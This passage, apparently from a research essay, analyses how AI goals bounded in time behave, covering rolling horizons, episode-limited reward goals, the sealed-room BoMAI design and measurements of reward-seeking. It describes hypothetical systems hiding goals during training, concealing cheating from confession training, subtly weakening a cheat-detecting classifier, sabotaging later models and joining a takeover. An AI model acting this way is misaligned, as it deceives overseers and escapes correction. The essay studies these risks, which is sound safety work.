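By Halevy's result, a goal that is both time-invariant and consistent must also be stationary. A goal that counts only the next few days can't be stationary, because moving two payments later by the same amount eventually pushes one of them past the cutoff. So every goal of this kind gives up either time invariance or consistency, wherever the bound is set.

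Giving up time invariance seems a small loss. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in consistency but none in stationarity, and a person who wants champagne on their birthday isn't making a mistake. Such preferences also seem fairly common. Halevy had students choose between, for example, $100 immediately and up to $110 a week later, then again after four or five weeks. More than half chose consistently, but only about three-quarters of those made stationary choices. By Halevy's own result, the other consistent students can't have been time-invariant either, so their preferences had the same combination of properties that a fixed deadline produces.

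### Agents that expect to break their plans

The harvest agent with the rolling horizon is naive, since it expects each morning to follow that morning's plan. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of someone who plays video games today, sincerely intending to clean their room tomorrow, and the next day again intends to clean it tomorrow. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will keep putting the task off, so it might clean half the room today or promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow. A precommitted agent can hold itself to its original plan even though its preferences will change.

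Lattimore and Hutter work out what a sophisticated agent would do by treating its later selves as players in a game, each controlling one step. They look for a rule that no player would want to break if all the others follow it. In the harvest example, one such rule is to harvest on days 2, 5, 8 and so on, if the crop is still there. On day 2 the agent knows that if it waits, it won't harvest until day 5, which is beyond its horizon, so it harvests. On days 0 and 1 it waits, because day 2 is within its horizon.

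Harvesting on days 0, 3, 6 and so on, or on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, is just as stable. The agent gets 1, 2 or 3 depending on which rule it expects itself to follow. Lattimore and Hutter found two such rules in their own example, and they regard this ambiguity as another reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

Setting a last possible day for the harvest would remove the ambiguity, but what the agent does this week would then depend on a date more than three months away that it doesn't care about. The agent would certainly harvest on the last day, so it would also harvest three days before that, and so on back to the start. If the last day is day 99, it harvests on day 0. If the last day is day 100, it harvests on day 1, and if it is day 101, on day 2.

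A naive agent could in principle learn from experience to be sophisticated. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes a procedure in which the agent observes how it behaved, makes a new plan on the assumption that it will behave that way again, and repeats this until its plans and behaviour match. In the harvest example without a last day, its plans and behaviour would never match. After seeing itself wait forever, the agent would decide to harvest immediately. Then, expecting to harvest on whatever day comes next, it would decide to wait, and so on.

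Precommitment is simpler if something in the world can enforce it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) treats an ordinary deadline as a commitment device because the deadline removes the option of doing the task later. If the crop rots after day 2, the agent with the rolling horizon harvests on day 2, as it originally planned. Its horizon still moves forward each day, but it no longer gains anything by waiting.

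### Whether an agent would change its own horizon

An agent with a rolling horizon might try to constrain its later selves, or to change what they care about, but only if it takes account of how its goal will change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a related case, in which an agent moves around a grid with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks over diamonds. If the agent steps on a certain square, the user can correct the reward function. An agent that takes account of this correction avoids the square and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its present objective will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the square, so the user can correct the reward function.

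A rolling horizon changes an agent's objective slightly every day, so the same distinction should apply. The naive harvest agent would not interfere with its later selves, because it expects them to do what it wants. The paper suggests that the learning algorithm may influence which kind of agent develops. Q-learning may tend to produce agents that ignore the change, while some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that consider it.

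If the agent does foresee the change, Miller and Yampolskiy's analysis indicates that it would prevent it by rewriting its own preferences, if it could. They consider a hypothetical advanced AI that weights rewards t periods away by 1/(1 + t), which also makes it inconsistent. If it can rewrite its preferences, it can replace these weights with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. Its later selves then keep applying the weights it had on the day of the rewrite.

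The same edit turns a rolling horizon into a fixed deadline. On day 0, the harvest agent would rewrite "today and the next two days" as "until day 2", and would then harvest on day 2. If it made the change on day 10, its deadline would be day 12. The edit doesn't make the agent more far-sighted. On day 0 it has no reason to want a later self that cares about day 3, because that self would put off the harvest.

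How hard the agent would try to bind itself depends on what it expects to do otherwise. If it expects to harvest on day 0, holding itself to day 2 is worth 2 to it, but if it expects to harvest on day 2 anyway, it gains nothing. Strotz thought that people don't bind themselves more often because the future is uncertain and they want to keep their options open. An agent that has tied itself to day 2 can't respond to a forecast of hail on day 1. Miller and Yampolskiy add that an AI may be unable to change its preferences, or may hide its ability to do so until it is free of human control. It might also bind its later self in other ways, even by making it less intelligent or less well informed. A language model could most obviously leave a note in a memory file, though a later session might ignore it.

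Reflection could also push the agent in the other direction. Carlsmith's reflective model tries to make its tangled motives coherent, and such a model might see a horizon that moves every day as arbitrary. On day 10 it cares about day 12, which it didn't care about on day 0, so it might conclude that every day matters. Discounting at a constant rate or weighting all days equally would make it consistent without tying it to a particular date, but its goal would no longer have an end.

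Strotz's advice to people who can't bind themselves even seems to favour this. He tells them to discount at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which their true weights are falling at the present moment. A rolling horizon's weights are flat until its edge, so the rate would be zero and every future day would count equally. But Strotz derived this rule for someone who spends a stock of goods gradually over a fixed period, and it works badly for the harvest, where an agent with equal weights may wait forever.

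An agent that judges the alternatives by its present weights should therefore prefer a fixed deadline, because only a fixed deadline guarantees in every situation that its later selves will do what it now wants. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that is still working out what its weights should be, and such an agent can't decide from consistency alone whether to fix the bound or drop it.

### Controllers that keep changing their plans

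The problem of inconsistency is easy to exaggerate, because engineers routinely rely on systems that keep replanning. Receding-horizon control, or model predictive control, is common in chemical plants and oil refineries. The controller predicts how the plant will behave over, say, the next ten minutes and works out the best sequence of settings for that period. It applies only the first setting, then moves the ten-minute window forward and calculates again. Programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead in a game work in much the same way, and Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare in them.

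They presume that this is because few games have rewards like those in their example. In the harvest example, the agent loses nothing today by waiting, and a better reward is always just inside the horizon. A controller that has to keep a tank at 80 degrees, however, loses something every minute the temperature is wrong, so it loses immediately by postponing the correction.

Discounting helps too. If the harvest agent keeps its rolling horizon but also discounts by a factor of 0.7 per day, then on day 1 it values harvesting on days 1, 2 and 3 at 2, 2.10 and 1.96, so it plans to harvest on day 2. On day 2 the crop is worth 3 immediately and 2.80 if it waits a day, so it harvests as planned. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that the loss from inconsistency, judged by the agent's original weights, can't be much larger than the total change in its weights from one step to the next. Cutting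 off a consistent set of weights far enough in the future therefore does little harm.

These examples show that a system with a rolling horizon can work well, so inconsistency might cause too little trouble for training to remove it or for the agent to notice it. But a controller's purpose usually extends beyond the horizon of its calculations. The refinery's owners want it to run for years, and the engineers use a short window because predictions get worse further ahead and longer windows take more computing time. They often add an estimate of the value of the plant's state at the end of the window, much as bootstrapping adds an estimate at a cut-off. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead is likewise trying to win the game, however long it lasts.

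### After the episode ends

Once a fixed deadline passes, every weight is zero, so the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its idealised agent a fixed lifetime and notes that "presumably the agent is then retired". Lattimore and Hutter's definitions require at least one present or future day to have a positive weight, so their theory doesn't cover an agent whose deadline has passed.

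But developers may well keep a model running. If the coding agent's only goal was for the program to work at step 20, and the customer asks for another change at step 21, the goal doesn't determine what the agent does. It might carry on out of habit, or act on a weaker motive that the goal had previously outweighed. Indifference to what happens after the deadline can also lead the agent to act harmfully before it. If the agent starts a background process that helps it finish by step 20, and arranging for the process to stop takes even a little effort, its goal gives it no reason to do so.

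A rolling horizon never runs out in this way. An agent that cares about the next hour in training will care about the next hour throughout its deployment, which suits it to running a website. The agent also always has something to lose if somebody switches it off. In Carlsmith's example, a takeover is at least six months away. An agent with a one-month horizon wouldn't help to prepare, but it might join in once success was less than a month away, if other systems had done the earlier work. An agent whose deadline fell in the first month would never have a reason to join.

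### What many episodes would teach

If training does teach a bound, the bound has to be relative to something, such as the start of the session ("until step 50") or the present ("for the next 50 steps"). It can't be a single calendar date, because the episodes take place at many different times. A bound that counts from the start is a fixed deadline within each session that resets in the next one.

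Training can separate a fixed deadline from a rolling horizon if an agent can put off a reward until after the episode. Suppose the harvest takes place in episodes that cover days 0 to 2, and the crop survives after the episode ends. The agent with the deadline earns 3 every time. The agent with the rolling horizon is still waiting when the episode ends and earns 0, so training penalizes its horizon. If instead the crop disappears after day 2, and both agents know this, both harvest on day 2 and earn 3. The end of the episode then acts as a commitment device, and training rewards both agents equally. In a deployment where the crop doesn't disappear, the agent with the rolling horizon would put off the harvest indefinitely.

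All this assumes that the agent can tell when the episode will end. Suppose it can't, and each step has a 2% chance of being the last. A reward one step further away is then 2% less likely to arrive in time, so the agent does best to discount by a factor of 0.98 per step. Lattimore and Hutter mention this as a standard justification for constant-rate discounting, using the example of an agent that might die at any step. Hiding the end of the episode therefore favours weights that fade gradually over weights that drop to zero at a set distance, as they do with a rolling horizon.

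Developers could encourage a true rolling horizon by giving each action its own period, for example by crediting each of the website agent's actions with the visits of the following hour. Carlsmith defines the episode relative to the moment when the model acts, so in this set-up the episode moves forward with the agent. Training still wouldn't teach the agent to delay forever, because waiting earns credit only if the reward arrives within the hour. Endless delay would be a risk mainly for an agent that had learned to care about the next hour and then planned naively for a new situation.

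Language models are typically trained with one score at the end of each session, which more plausibly teaches a deadline for the session than a rolling horizon. The remaining period covered by the reward gets shorter as the session goes on, and the model can see from the transcript where the session began. The deadline may be tied to an event such as handing over the work, and would then move later whenever the user asks for more.

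Real models may not weight future outcomes as neatly as any of these schemes. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), language models chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, and most made choices that didn't appear to fit any standard form of discounting. For Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, the appeal of the later payment often didn't even change steadily with the delay and the size of the premium. But if a model did learn a deadline for each session, the period it cared about would reset when a new session began, and it would have no reason in one session to prepare for the next.

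## Why goals about reward come with an episode limit

A deadline that resets every session is easiest to explain if the model wants reward. The goal of getting reward for this episode already includes a time limit, because an episode is the period that one reward covers. A program can work or fail on any day, so a model that wants working code has to get its deadline from something other than that goal.

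The difference is visible in the notation used earlier. A world-directed goal has the form U = Σ_t m(t)·u(s_t), and something has to fix the weights m(t). A goal about the reward for episode i is just

U = R_i

where R_i is a single number. Once that number is final, nothing the agent does can change U, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The limit also adjusts to the session. "By step 50" is the right end point for some sessions and the wrong one for others, but "reward for this episode" fits a session of any length. The agent doesn't even need to know when the episode will end, as long as it wants that episode's score whenever the score arrives.

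### After the score is in

Suppose the coding agent submits its program at step 20 and the grader scores it, but the software leaves the agent connected for a few more steps. The agent notices that a change of date format may break the program next year. A repair would raise the program's chance of surviving the year from 0.60 to 0.95, and the agent counts the effort of the repair as a loss of 0.05.

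| What the agent wants | Gain from the repair | Gain after subtracting effort |
|---|---|---|
| A high score for this episode | 0 | −0.05 |
| A program that works at handover | 0 | −0.05 |
| A program that works next year | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Only the last agent makes the repair. The middle row shows that a goal about code can have an end date too, but "at handover" adds a condition to the idea of a working program. The episode, by contrast, is part of what defines a score for this episode.

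The two kinds of goal also respond differently when developers base reward on a forecast. If the grader estimates at step 20 how well the program will run next year, an agent that wants a high score will make the repair before handover if the grader is likely to notice it. Once the forecast is made, the agent doesn't care how the program actually runs next year or whether the forecast was right. This training can therefore produce very far-sighted work from a system with a within-episode goal.

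### The agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use this property to design an AI that has no use for power over the outside world. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is a theoretical algorithm that would need far too much computation to run. The set-up works like this:

1. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
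2. At each step j of an episode with m steps, the agent chooses actions to maximise the reward it expects from the rest of that episode, E[r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_{m−1}].
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode finishes first. The agent gets 0 for any steps that remain.
4. The door opens and the operator leaves. Only then can the agent's words affect anything outside, and by then its rewards for the episode are settled.

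An agent that maximised reward over its whole lifetime might have an incentive to take control of the supply of reward and remove anyone who could interfere. BoMAI has no such incentive because it maximises reward only within the current episode, and the plan would yield reward too late to count.

The room alone wouldn't have this effect on an agent that wants working code, because this agent cares what happens after the operator carries the program out and installs it. The room only delays the agent's influence on the world. The agent might add features that make the program hard to remove, or persuade the operator to give it an internet connection next week so that it can carry out repairs.

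BoMAI's design also depends on the agent believing that outside events can't affect its reward. The agent has to learn how the world works from experience, and its experience fits two accounts equally well. In one, the reward is whatever the operator types, and in the other, it is whatever number the computer has stored. Cohen and colleagues point out that stored rewards can be changed, so an agent that held the second view might trick the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the computer's memory.

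The asymmetry between goals about reward and goals about the world needs a qualification, because "reward for this episode" specifies which score matters but not when that score becomes final. If somebody can revise the score next month, an agent that wants a high score for today's work has a reason to care about next month. Redwood Research mentions a speculative version in which a system helps future AIs take over because it expects them to reward it retroactively.

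Cohen and colleagues make the unwanted models of the world less probable from the start. The agent plans with the single most probable model, and a model's initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model can use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, a model that needs ten more memory cells starts out about a thousandth as probable. Tracking outside events during the episode should take extra memory. In the models that use less memory, the outside world is frozen until the episode is over.

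The researchers prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles for good on harmless models approaches 1. A harmless model here is one in which an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The proof and the set-up need several assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models that the agent considers.
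- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't harmless needs more memory than the true one.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The assumption about memory is the least certain. To support it, Cohen and colleagues report that memory use increased with environment size among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard. This suggests that larger systems take more memory to model, but it falls far short of establishing the specific comparison the proof needs.

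The agent would still be useful. A human mentor chooses the actions in some exploratory episodes, which become rarer over time. Under a further assumption about the mentor, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. But this result applies only in the limit, and it doesn't prevent misconduct inside the room. The agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, even if they are wrong. It may also have a reason to keep the operator from leaving, since it earns nothing after the operator presses the button.

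A coding agent with internet access isn't confined to a sealed room, so it can affect the outside world, including the grader's computer, before the grader scores its work.

### Other goals close to reward

A system could do equally well in training by pursuing any of several goals, including the score that a grader assigns. Redwood Research calls a system with one of these goals a fitness-seeker. "Fitness" means whatever leads training and developers to keep a pattern of behaviour, and a fitness-seeker wants either the pattern to be kept or something that closely causes this. The main types of fitness-seeker have different time limits on their goals.

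| What the system wants | How far its concern extends |
|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | To the reward that the current action shares with the others in its episode |
| Return on the action | To the last reward that training credits to that one action |
| Influence in deployment | Through the current round of selection, or through the deployment |

Return is the total reward from an action onward. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, return is the same for every action in the episode, so a system that seeks return behaves just like one that seeks reward on the episode.

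Wanting the highest total reward for a session and wanting the highest return on each action can lead to different choices when training scores steps separately, as the MONA method of Farquhar and colleagues does. Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program. Thorough tests score 0.8, including the overseer's approval, and lead to a program that scores 0.6. Easy tests score 0.5 and lead to a program that scores 1. An agent that wants the highest total for the session prefers easy tests, which bring the total to 1.5 instead of 1.4. But MONA credits the first step only with its own score, so training favours an agent that wants return on the action and therefore prefers thorough tests. Redwood Research thinks such an agent might also be safer, because taking over the world in one action would be nearly impossible, although the agent might still find ways to coordinate across actions.

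A system that seeks influence wants to be the one doing the work after training, and it will give up reward for this if necessary. Redwood Research expects such a system to care about its influence for about as long as it faces selection, and considers caring about decades ahead more typical of a schemer. This limit is much looser than an episode because a deployment may have no planned end. A system that has already secured its place also has little more to gain in the near term, so a slight interest in its influence further ahead could become its main reason for acting.

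Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could distinguish between some of these goals. Developers sincerely offer the system full control of its weights and training process in an isolated container. A system that wants only reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers may then decide not to deploy it. A system that wants influence, or as much reward as possible over all later episodes, should decline. The test therefore partly distinguishes systems by their time horizon. Its weakness is that the system may not believe the offer, since developers could interrupt it and train it not to accept.

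One reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers is that a schemer's extra reasoning may atrophy if training never uses it. Redwood Research concedes that this doesn't favour influence-seekers over schemers, because an influence-seeker's willingness to gain influence by means other than good performance also goes unused in training. The argument also doesn't establish whether a model that wants reward wants it for this episode or for all episodes, because both goals call for the same reasoning if episodes never affect one another.

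Real systems would probably have mixed motives, and a limit on the main one may then achieve less than it seems to. Suppose the coding agent's goal is

U = R_i + 0.01·L

where L is 1 if the program still works next year and 0 if it doesn't. During the session, the score decides nearly everything. Once the score is final, R_i is the same whatever the agent does, and the small term decides alone. If the repair takes no effort, this agent makes it, just as an agent that cared about nothing but the program would.

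The same reasoning applies to worse motives. Redwood Research warns that a small desire for long-term power could lead a fitness-seeker to undermine the developers' later models. Such sabotage may barely reduce the fitness-seeker's immediate reward, and its desire for reward gives it no reason to avoid getting caught much later. But a small long-term motive should make little difference in an honest test, where the immediate reward is large.

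It is also unclear what a reward-seeker does in deployment, when there may be no reward to seek. It might keep acting as if it were in training, no matter how strong the evidence that it isn't, because in training that habit keeps it from slacking off by mistake. Or its desire for reward might weaken as it becomes more confident that nobody is scoring it, and its other motives would then have more influence.

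### This episode's reward or everyone's

Like "working code", the word "reward" doesn't specify an episode. Whether a goal about reward has an episode limit depends on what the model counts as itself, as it did for the maths model whose goal was to solve the problem personally. If "my reward" means this session's reward, the goal is limited to the episode. But it could also mean high scores for every copy that shares the model's weights, or for every model with its name, and then the goal wouldn't stop at the end of the episode.

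One essay on this choice argues that a model's early training may favour the broad reading. The texts that models learn from usually refer to a named AI as one thing rather than as millions of separate sessions. Developers may strengthen this by training a model to have a consistent character. If that happens before most of the reinforcement learning, a model that starts to pursue reward may already think of itself as the weights that all its copies share. The essay gives the example of a model that researchers had trained to cheat. When they asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect cheating, it reasoned about how to subtly weaken the instructions, although nobody would apply the classifier in that session. The essay treats this as weak evidence, since researchers had built the model to show such behaviour.

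Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect, but only if episodes affect one another. For example, suppose a model is trained to confess. After each task, it reports in a separate episode whether it cheated, and an honest report earns reward. Suppose honesty earns 0.9 and hiding the cheating earns 0.6 on average. Hiding it also stops developers from fixing the flaw that allowed it, which adds 0.1 to the model's score in each of ten later episodes.

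| What the model wants | Value of confessing | Value of hiding the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on this episode | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reward on this episode and the next ten | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The model with the broader goal hides the trick and earns 0.3 less in the confession episode, so training discourages this choice. Similar conflicts could arise when several copies work on the same program and each is scored on its own part, because a copy that helps another has less time for its own task. A model might also waste effort leaving clues for later sessions or trying to influence a future grader. According to the essay, current training mostly lacks these interactions, but they will probably become more common.

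A model that wants reward on later episodes could respond by hiding that goal. It would confess for now, so that training doesn't change the goal, and act on it later. A reward-seeker is in some ways well placed to do this, since it already has to understand how developers oversee it. But it also faces temptations that an AI with an unrelated long-term goal wouldn't. An AI that wants paperclips can get very few in training, so it loses little by waiting, whereas the reward-seeker can often increase another copy's reward immediately. Each time it accepts a lower score to do so, training could change its goal.

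That change might also be small, because both models want reward and differ only in which reward they count as their own. An update might therefore narrow the goal before the model learns to hide it. Unfortunately, the similarity also makes the opposite change easy. A model that cares only about the current episode has little reason to resist a slightly wider goal if its current score stays the same. Notes passed between sessions could then widen the goal further after the developers have finished testing the model.

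For models in the near future, the essay's author tentatively divides reward-seekers as follows:

- 55% want reward only on the current episode.
- 25% want it on later episodes too and hide this in training.
- 20% want it on later episodes too and don't hide it.

The author leans towards the narrow reading because near-future models probably won't be good at protecting their goals, their sense of self is easy to change, and some episodes will probably interact. These are one person's judgements about hypothetical systems, and the author still assigns a 45% probability to reward-seekers whose goals extend past the episode. An episode limit is more natural for a goal about reward than for a goal about code, but a model could easily learn a goal about reward without the limit.

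### Whether training increases reward-seeking

The episode limit matters only if models come to care about reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If the code changes with the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader.

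The researchers measured the difference between the copies as

Δ = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

where p₁ is how often a model uses a style when the grader supposedly prefers it, and p₂ is how often it does so when the grader supposedly prefers the alternative. They compared four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader rose during the run. The models' choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to every authority.

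The effect also appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and Δ is calculated from these rates.

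| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Training that taught models to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original version of the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that had learned to tamper with its tests. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

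It is uncertain how general this effect is. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and the increase was weaker on some of the tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

These results don't show whether the models care about reward beyond the current episode. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that wants reward on the current episode would break the promise, but a model that wants reward for all its copies, or a schemer that wants to avoid modification, might break it too. Most of the tasks were also short. The same method could test for a time horizon if the documents described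 a style that raises the current score but leads developers to lower every later score. A second copy of the model would get documents that make the same claim about the other style. In both cases, a model that cares only about the current episode should use the style described as raising the current score, and one that cares about later episodes should avoid it.

Theoretical work on why such traits spread also leaves the question open. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, with enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it starts out very improbable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework can show why a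 trait that researchers have chosen to measure spreads, but calling that trait "reward-seeking" doesn't specify whose reward the model seeks or over what period.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

where z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait and w is how much training increases that kind of attempt relative to the average. In the paper's small example, a trait that the reward ignores becomes more common if it tends to accompany good actions, and less common if it tends to accompany bad ones. If no available action shows the trait, training can't change it in either direction.

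Concern for later episodes falls under that last case as long as episodes don't interact, because it never affects what the model does. Confession training changes this. If half of a model's attempts hide the trick and half confess, with the rewards given above, the covariance between hiding and reward is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.075, so hiding becomes rarer. But this calculation tracks only hiding, which would become rarer in the same way whether the model stopped caring about later rewards or only stopped acting on them.

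## Whether time-limited goals are harder to learn

When two goals earn the same reward in every episode, the rewards can't determine which one a model learns, so the model is more likely to learn the easier one. A deadline might make a goal harder to learn because the goal takes longer to describe, because acting on it well requires a more complicated policy, or because an agent needs more experience to learn how to achieve it. A deadline can make a goal harder in one of these ways and easier in another, since it may lengthen the description slightly but tends to reduce the experience an agent needs.

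### What a deadline adds to the description

The stamp-collecting example in *Non-myopia stories* compares the lengths of two goals in English. To get from length to a prediction about training, one needs a rule that connects description length to probability. The usual choice is a simplicity prior, which gives a goal whose shortest description takes K bits a starting weight proportional to 2^(−K). If the deadline adds b bits to the description, then

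(weight of the goal with the deadline) / (weight of the goal without it) = 2^(−b)

Three extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 8, and ten reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. Training can reverse this. Suppose that, in some choices, the goal with the deadline always leads to the rewarded action and the goal without it does so only half the time. Each such choice doubles the odds in favour of the deadline, so three of them cancel three bits. If every choice suits both goals equally, the odds stay at 8 to 1 against the deadline however long training lasts.

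Training probably doesn't follow this rule so closely. Carlsmith discusses research suggesting that a network with random parameters is more likely to implement a simple function than a complex one, which would favour simplicity before training starts. He hadn't studied this research in depth, and he finds another explanation more compelling, which is that a simpler algorithm uses fewer parameters and the network can use the spare ones to earn more reward. He also says that a preference for simplicity is useful when a network models the world, because real patterns tend to be simple. This reason doesn't carry over easily to goals, he argues, because there is no correct goal for the network to discover unless some form of moral realism is true.

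The size of b also depends on the language of the description. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the notation with the operators F and G, "the tests always pass" is G p, but "the tests pass for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 terms, one for each step (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*). Other specification languages can express the same limit briefly. Theorists often ignore the choice of language because it changes description lengths by no more than a constant, but Carlsmith doubts that one can always do so. If the two goals differ by only a few bits, a constant could easily change which one has the shorter description.

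He therefore prefers to count the parameters that the network itself uses, and that count depends on which concepts the network already has. The coding agent has to track the end of its session whatever its goal is, so a deadline only adds the parameters needed to connect this concept to the goal. Carlsmith calls such a connection a "pointer", a term he takes from Hubinger, and gives a rough argument that pointers need few parameters. If a model had 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, it could give each one its own 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept would take at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He was comparing the goals of schemers with those of other models, but the same reasoning applies to an end date.

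Whether 50 extra bits matter much depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple goals have an advantage because they save parameters, 50 out of a trillion should hardly matter. But if training follows the 2^(−K) rule, 50 extra bits reduce a goal's weight by a factor of about a quadrillion. The pointer argument is therefore reassuring only under the parameter explanation, which Carlsmith finds more compelling.

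A very strong preference for simplicity would also have strange consequences. Carlsmith imagines that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal. A model trained to collect gold coins might then end up with that goal, even though hydrogen never came up in training. He doubts this would happen. One could reply that networks more easily adopt goals based on concepts that matter in training, but that might also make goals with a deadline easier to learn. If the grader always runs the tests at handover, handover is a very prominent event in training.

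Finally, "over all time" may need encoding too. "The program works" doesn't mention time, and adding "at every later date" lengthens it, just as adding "at handover" does. An agent that cares about an endless future may also need a discount rate to compare programs that will all break eventually. So b could be zero or even negative.

### How complicated the best policy is

In standard problems with discounted reward and no last step, the best action doesn't depend on the time, because some fixed rule that assigns one action to each state does at least as well as any other policy (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*). Algorithms can find such a rule in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. With a deadline, the agent may need a different rule for each number of steps left, as in the Last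 Moment problem. With ten states and 100 steps, it may need up to 1,000 choices instead of ten.

Finding those choices can also take far more computation. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) examines how hard it is to decide whether a given action is the best first move with a fixed number of steps left. The standard method works backwards from the deadline one step at a time. A deadline of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write down, and each extra digit doubles the number of steps the method may have to work through. Balaji and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. But the proof relies on deadlines that are enormous compared with the rest of the problem, and working backwards through a few hundred steps doesn't take much computation.

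An agent that accepts slightly less than the best result also needs to keep much less track of time. *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2012) studies agents that have to reach a target within a fixed number of steps. In one example, the agent chooses between a gamble with a 50% chance of reaching the target in two steps and a safe route that always takes three. It should gamble if it has exactly two steps left and take the safe route if it has more, so the time left affects its choice only at the end.

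They proved that an agent can get within ε of the best possible chance of success with a counter of at most

log₂ log₂(1/ε) + n + 1 bits

where n is the number of states. The length of the deadline doesn't appear in this formula. With ten states and an ε of about 0.001, the counter needs about 14 bits, whether the agent has a million steps or a billion. By the same proof, an agent with more than about 20,000 steps can ignore the deadline and still come within 0.001 of the best result. Behaving exactly optimally can be far more complicated, but a learning algorithm rarely achieves that anyway.

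If a deadline is far away, an agent that acts as if it had none loses almost nothing, so training does little to teach it the deadline. This supports the default argument even if deadlines are easy to learn.

The comparison with a fixed rule also assumes that the agent without a deadline will act forever. The coding agent's session ends at step 20, so its best action depends on how many steps are left, even if it cares about later years. The goal without an end date therefore no longer has the simpler policy. A network that computes its actions from a goal and a countdown also doesn't have to store a separate rule for every step.

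### Why short horizons can be simpler

Apart from any need to track time, a shorter horizon makes an agent's policy simpler. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, measured horizons by the discount factor γ. They fixed the states, actions and rewards, then counted how many policies could be optimal as the rules for moving between states varied.

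With γ at 0, the agent maximizes immediate reward, so only one policy can be best (unless two actions tie). As γ increases, more policies join the set that can be best, and none drop out. With γ close to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For two actions and ten states, the number of policies that can be best rises from 1 to at least 256, out of 1,024 possible policies.

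With fewer candidate policies, an agent is less likely to choose one that fits only the quirks of its data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and gave an agent 5 to 50 short recordings of experience in each. They scored its policies with γ at 0.99. On average, the agent did best when it planned with a γ well below 0.99, and the best γ for planning rose as it got more data. In a separate test, they used a program that simulates possible futures before each move, and the best search depth also grew with the number of simulations.

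*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent must have learned a model of how its environment works if it can achieve goals with several parts over many steps. It also shows that an agent that looks only at immediate results can act optimally without such a model.

These results favour short horizons over long ones, but they don't favour deadlines. The agents in Jiang and colleagues' experiment never used a clock, because the weight of a reward depended only on how far away it was. Like the refinery controller, they planned over a shorter period than their objective covered. A short horizon may also make learning only slightly easier for a language model. If its work already requires a model of the world and plans that cover fifty turns, caring about next year takes fewer new capabilities than it would for an agent that otherwise looks one step ahead.

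### How much experience each goal needs

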